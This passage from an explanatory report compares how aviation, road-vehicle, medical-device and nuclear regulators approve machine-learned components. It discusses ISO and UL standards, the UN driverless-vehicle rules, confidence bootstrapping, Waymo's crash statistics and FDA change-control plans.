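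However, the landing aid has no full specification apart from its data, so a condition missing from the data is likely to be missing from the checks too. The safety record of ordinary software is therefore not evidence about a process with this weakness.

A maker could meet every objective in the table above and still not know how often conditions will depart from the design, or how the aid will behave when they do and the monitor raises no alert. The ODD may include distributions for the listed parameters, and robustness tests may yield failure rates for conditions that can be staged, but neither provides figures for all departures combined. The critics of learning assurance are right about this, and a certifier should not treat a complete file as a substitute for figures for both unknowns.

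The missing figures matter less at level C but can still decide the outcome. The hypothetical landing aid fails dangerously on 6 approaches in a million, within the limit of 10 in a million for a major failure. If departures are ten times as common as assumed, or if the aid fails on every departure that the monitor misses, the rate rises to about 51 in a million, five times the limit. A certifier with only the maker's best guesses could not tell whether the aid was acceptable.

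The "net safety benefit" idea in EASA's draft also depends on these guesses. It would allow a system's required assurance level to be lowered by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. EASA would exclude the most catastrophic failures, set a minimum level and have a governance board judge each case. Giving credit for prevented accidents is reasonable, since refusing a useful aid can also lead to deaths. But a landing aid does most of its good in common conditions, where the maker has plenty of data, and probably does most of its harm in rare ones. The estimate of net benefit will therefore tend to be too favourable unless somebody examines the rare conditions as carefully as the common ones.

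The same draft raises a more promising possibility, shadow operations, in which a system runs during real flights to collect data. At level C, the data could replace the two separate guesses with one measurement. If 100 airplanes each made four landings a day with the aid switched on and its output hidden from the pilots, they would complete about 146,000 approaches a year. If satellite navigation supplied the true position each time and the aid made no dangerous mistake in two years, the zero-failure rule would put its failure rate below about 1 in 100,000 approaches.

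That result would include departures that nobody had listed, roughly as often as they occur. The maker would have to keep the network unchanged for the two years and discount approaches made in the same weather to the same runway, so in practice the trial would take longer. The limit for a hazardous failure is a hundred times stricter, so the same fleet would need about 200 years.

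## How do regulators of road vehicles and medical devices approve learned components?

The first aviation standard for learned components will allow them only where a failure does limited harm. Road vehicles and medical devices already use them where a failure can do more harm. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Nobody in either sector first proved that the failure rate was very low. Regulators rely on a documented safety argument, a modest-sized trial, or both, and on detecting problems later and acting on them. This approach is defensible mainly because one mistake usually harms few people, and because the human driving and missed eye examinations that these systems replace also cause considerable harm.

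### Known and unknown scenarios

The car industry's basic safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is exposed to the situation and how well people could control it. These ratings determine how strict the development process must be. The exposure rating is a rough version of P(departure), because engineers choose one of a few broad classes, the highest of which starts at about a tenth of driving time. Rare situations therefore get less attention, which is sensible if there is only one but not if there are a hundred thousand, as in Koopman's second imaginary world.

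ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that have no fault but meet a situation they cannot handle. It divides all possible scenarios into four groups.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers confirm by testing that the car copes | Engineers change the design or restrict the operational design domain (ODD) until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | No action needed, but nobody can tell these apart from the unsafe ones | Engineers search for them and argue that those still undiscovered are rare enough |

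A pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk was probably an unknown unsafe scenario for Uber's engineers until the March 2018 crash made it a known one. If the revised software works as Uber told investigators, the scenario is now known and safe.

The maker cannot list every unknown unsafe scenario, so it has to limit their total risk. It sets an acceptance criterion, such as a crash rate below that of human drivers, then converts this into a validation target, such as a number of hours to drive without a dangerous event. For a limit of one event per million hours, the zero-failure rule would give a target of three million hours. The maker must also search for unknown unsafe scenarios, for example through long drives on varied roads and randomised simulation, and keep searching after the car goes on sale.

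ISO 21448 leaves the numerical targets to the manufacturer. A certifier could learn more from the search for unsafe scenarios if the manufacturer also reported how often it found new ones. If the latest 100,000 hours of testing revealed a new unsafe scenario every thousand hours, many more must remain, regardless of how many the engineers have already fixed.

### The safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to components that use AI. Salako and Muhammad describe it as guidance for building convincing safety claims about such components. Like Europe's learning assurance for aircraft, it sets requirements for data, training, verification and monitoring in use, but it does not set a failure rate.

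Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which covers the whole safety argument for an autonomous vehicle. The maker must write a safety case, which starts from the broad claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. For example, track tests, simulations and an analysis of the headlights might support the claim that the car detects pedestrians at night early enough to stop. UL 4600 also lists many things that could go wrong, and the maker must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then looks for gaps in the safety case.

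The most useful part for rare conditions is the safety performance indicator, a measurement chosen because a bad value would disprove a claim in the safety case. Suppose the safety case claims that the car detects a pedestrian late no more than once in a million encounters. The company counts late detections across its fleet, and if there are five in the first million encounters, the claim is wrong and the argument must be revised. Data from service can therefore correct a guess about how the car will behave, but the first version of the safety case still rests on that guess. The assessor checks whether the argument is coherent, not whether the car will crash less than human drivers do.

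### The UN rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible, and demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After deployment, they must monitor and report the system's performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

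The rules come in two legal forms. The first, a UN Regulation, is for countries that approve vehicle types and accept one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July, it will be considered adopted and take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. That would be the end of January 2027, and CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who also expects January. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries such as the United States and Canada. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a country cannot enforce it until it has completed its own rulemaking.

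The performance standard is a competent and careful human driver, which neither form defines numerically. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China's representative said its national regulation would build on the global text with more detailed provisions.

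In May 2026, the UK proposed that each maker explain how it determines and applies the careful-driver standard. The proposal allows several approaches, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). For example, a maker could compare its system with a model of a reference driver or list the behaviour expected of a careful driver. Two makers could use different measures to meet the same rule, so an approval authority would have to decide whether both were strict enough.

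### Approval before sale and certification by the maker

European countries use type approval. An authority examines a vehicle type before sale, and its approval is valid throughout the European Union. The European Commission (2025) notes that EU law incorporates UN regulations into this system, so European authorities can approve vehicles under the new Regulation. The EU's own 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles originally applied only to small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 vehicles of a type a year. This cap limited how many people a mistaken approval could harm.

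In the United States, a manufacturer may sell a car once it has itself certified that the car meets federal standards, which cover parts such as brakes and lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall. No federal standard includes a test of how well a car drives itself, though some states, including California, require permits for driverless operation.

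NHTSA has studied how 81 existing standards might apply to automated vehicles with unusual designs. In January, it asked for public comments on the draft global rules, partly to decide how they might relate to American regulation (NHTSA, 2026). However, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency spent the first half of the year pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers, so a demanding federal approval process seems unlikely soon.

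Under European type approval, an outside authority can reject a weak safety case before anyone is hurt. An American regulator might ask how far a system can detect objects in glare only after several crashes, as NHTSA did with Tesla. But a European authority also lacks a measured failure rate when it approves the first car of a type. The American approach has produced most of the evidence on how driverless cars perform, because it let companies start operating early.

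### Starting with little exposure

A company can start with a few cars, watch them for a while and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues turned this approach into a statistical method called confidence bootstrapping. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the company bases each expansion on a conservative prediction that the cars will operate safely for a limited period, and each safe period strengthens the next prediction.

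A simplified version shows how it works. Before the first trip, an assessor is confident with probability θ that the car has a serious crash no more often than g per mile. If the car misses that goal, its crash rate is some unknown q, which the assessor doesn't try to guess. After n miles without a serious crash, the chance that the next m miles will also be free of one is at least the lowest value, over all possible q, of

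[θ(1 − g)^(n+m) + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

Suppose that θ is 90 percent and g is one serious crash in 100 million miles. The table gives the guaranteed chance of completing the next stage without a serious crash.

| Safe miles so far | Next stage as long as all the driving so far | Next stage ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 91.8% |
| 1 million | 96.4% | 83.9% |
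| 10 million | 88.1% | 34.1% |

Before any driving, the guarantee for the first 100,000 miles is only about 90 percent, so the company keeps the fleet small and may put a safety driver in each car. The safe miles then rule out the worst cars, just as test flights expose the worst software. When the next stage is as long as all the driving so far, the worst remaining case is a car that had roughly an even chance of driving this far safely.

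The last row shows where the method changes for a learned component. For conventional flight software, the assessor could claim a high probability that the software had no dangerous fault, and the guarantee never fell below that probability. Even a car that meets its goal will eventually crash, so the company cannot realistically promise no serious crash in the next 100 million miles. Over distances that long, it has to argue that the crash rate is tolerable. This argument is much easier to make for cars than for airliners because society already tolerates a crash rate on the roads.

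### Waymo's record

Waymo is the best example of such an expansion. Its public driverless service started in Phoenix in 2020 and by 2024 had spread to San Francisco, Los Angeles and, on a small scale, Austin. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

Waymo publishes percentage reductions in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's own crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

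| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark for the same miles | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it divides police-reported crashes by miles driven in the same counties, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that people don't report, about 32 percent of the total. It doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfair to Waymo.

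The method counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A taxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same rate per vehicle, but its rate would seem twice as high if it were compared with the human rate per crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study that used this general method, covered the first 56.7 million miles.

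The improvement varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, so this type now accounts for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals do not show whether the taxi struck the other car or was struck by it.

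An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, supports the main result. IIHS had to judge which of 736 crashes reported by several companies a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and it counted 22 percent of them. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because the estimate is based on 64 driverless crashes, its margin of error from chance alone runs from roughly 60 to 76 percent. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

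Waymo states that its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths, and a simple calculation supports this. At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average human driving would produce about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even with no deaths, the data would show only that Waymo's rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human average.

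At most three of the crashes in the table were fatal, because the serious-injury category includes deaths. That count could rise, since Waymo marks a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report. The result for serious injuries is still fairly robust, because three more cases would lower the reduction only from 95 to 90 percent. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the reconstructions can include only the kinds of crash that humans have already had.

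### Updates, new places and the average driver

Many versions of the software drove the 271 million miles. Waymo replies that recent versions dominate because the fleet has grown, that safety researchers routinely pool versions, and that each release must pass its own safety review. The mileage figures partly support the first point. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. Average human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance. If one version ran for the whole quarter without a serious crash, Waymo could say with confidence that this version was safer than the average human driver.

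If an update tripled a large fleet's rate of serious crashes, the expected number per quarter would rise from about 0.6 to 1.7, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. A 50 percent rise in injury crashes, from about 34 to 51 per quarter, would probably be noticeable. Crash counts from a large fleet can therefore show when routine driving gets worse, but a change that affects only rare conditions could remain hidden for years.

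One argument for counting miles driven before an update is that a conventional safety subsystem stays the same. Zhao and colleagues consider this a possible first approximation if the subsystem keeps the overall failure rate low whatever the learned component does, but they add that retraining changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. Salako and Muhammad cite later work that carries evidence across an update, but the assessor must then assume that the update was an improvement, which is often in doubt after retraining.

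A growing ODD causes a similar problem. Waymo's results remained good when it added Atlanta to the comparison, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the 8.6 million miles it drove there, so having none proves very little. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall and that it has too few motorway miles for a comparison. The record is therefore evidence about mapped city streets in mild weather, including the unexpected events that occurred there.

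Waymo's count also excludes crashes in which a stopped taxi makes two other cars collide without being touched itself, because police data would not list the taxi as a crashed vehicle either. This treats the two sources consistently, but the omission matters more for a fleet whose cars can all stop at once, as some did in the San Francisco power failure.

Most of the argument has been about the choice of benchmark. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, while the UN standard is a careful driver. Waymo has no crash rate for careful drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. In simulations, it uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. Real drivers like this would need to have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human average to match Waymo's rate.

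*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment. Newer cars therefore explain little of Waymo's lower claim numbers.

Location may explain part of Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes. Its human-driver benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles, partly because its taxis drive in crowded areas. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco taxis' 90 percent reduction would be 73 percent. IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, though that figure covers less severe crashes and uses data only through 2024.

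*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. This could lower the injury figures, because an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. But airbags inflate in empty taxis too, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction.

Together, the objections could considerably reduce Waymo's safety advantage without removing it. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. No one can yet show the same for its competitors. IIHS points out that American companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

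### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires stronger clinical evidence. For an AI device that reads images, the evidence usually includes sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the device detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears.

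In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. It detected 173 of the 198 analysed patients who had the disease, or 87 percent, and correctly cleared about 90 percent of those who did not. The trial's targets, fixed in advance, were 85 percent for detecting the disease and 82.5 percent for correctly clearing patients without it.

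The device misses one sick patient in eight, a rate that would be far too high by aviation's standards. It is acceptable for diabetic eye screening because many people with diabetes never get an eye examination, the disease usually progresses slowly, and a patient with a negative result should return in a year. The device also has a runtime monitor with a safe fallback. It rejects photographs that are too poor to read, and the clinic then takes another or refers the patient to a specialist, a delay that does little harm.

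Most other devices reached the market with weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues, in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), examined 130 of them and found that 126 had only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. They also trained networks to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital and found that the networks were less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. A regulator that cleared a device based on one hospital's archived data could easily miss such a drop in accuracy.

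### Changes and mistakes after clearance

An AI device may need retraining when a hospital buys new scanners, and a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, American law has let makers seek approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the intended changes, such as accepting images from two more types of retinal camera
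- a protocol for making and testing them, with the data, the pass marks and what happens if the device fails
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another

If the retrained network passes its tests, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. The device must keep the same intended use, and anyone claiming that a later product is equivalent must compare it with the version from before the planned changes. Otherwise, a series of small changes could produce a device very different from any the FDA had examined.

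Such a plan is a more practical answer to retraining than aviation has found so far. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of an eye-disease network behaved differently from one another on a new type of camera, and a good plan would require a test on such a camera. But a maker can plan only for changes it foresees. The plan also doesn't help if the patients change while the network stays the same, unless the maker monitors the network's performance.

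Evidence about how devices perform after authorisation is weak. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised devices had been involved in recalls, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The other 890 devices may not all be performing well. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events and judged the system insufficient for assessing such devices. A missed tumour is harder to trace to a device than a stopped pump, because the doctor may find the tumour a year later and never connect it with the software. Nobody can calculate an error rate from reported incidents without knowing how many patients the device examined.

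A pilot in Utah shows that the first stage of a medical deployment can prove little. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that an AI from Nolla Health is allowed to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

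If the doctors find no error in the first 100 prescriptions, the zero-failure rule puts the error rate below about 3 percent. After 500 without an error, the limit is about 0.6 percent, which would still allow up to 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 later patients. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free reviews. The rule holds only if later patients resemble the first 500 and reviewers recognise every mistake.

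The pilot is still reasonable because the state lets the AI choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from each error. The state has not proved that errors are very rare, so the same 500 reviews would be far too few for an AI that chooses chemotherapy.

### Airliners and reactors

An airline could also start small, with one aircraft and a few flights a week, but each flight would carry a full load of passengers. If an assessor is 90 percent confident that the first stage will have no fatal accident, the chance of one could still be as high as 10 percent. A fatal taxi accident usually kills one or two people, so at that level of risk the expected number of deaths is less than 0.2. For an airliner accident that kills all 150 people on board, it is 15. No authority would allow that, so assessors need most of their confidence before the first passenger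 boards. Such confidence is hardest to obtain for a learned component that works from camera images.

The benchmark is also much stricter in aviation. Waymo's three serious crashes are informative because human drivers would have had 58 over the same mileage. Conventional airliners almost never crash. A landing aid would need 30 million failure-free approaches to support the limit for a hazardous failure, which is most of a year's airline traffic worldwide.

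Reactors are worse in this respect because there are so few of them. It takes about 3,000 demands without a failure to support nuclear regulators' typical limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. If each of the world's 440 or so power reactors had the same system and needed it once a year, reaching that number would take nearly seven years, and the first failure could force a whole region to evacuate. Engineers therefore test protection systems with simulated demands. These tests are more credible for a system that reads a few temperatures and pressures than for one that interprets images.

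Aviation can still reduce the risk of first use by trying a component on cargo drones over empty land, or by running it on passenger flights with its output hidden from the pilots. Results from the drones might not apply to passenger aircraft, which have different speeds, runways and fallbacks. Hidden operation tests the component in the right conditions at almost no risk, but it cannot show how pilots behave once they trust the aid, or whether they would notice in time that it had placed the runway fifty metres too far to the left.
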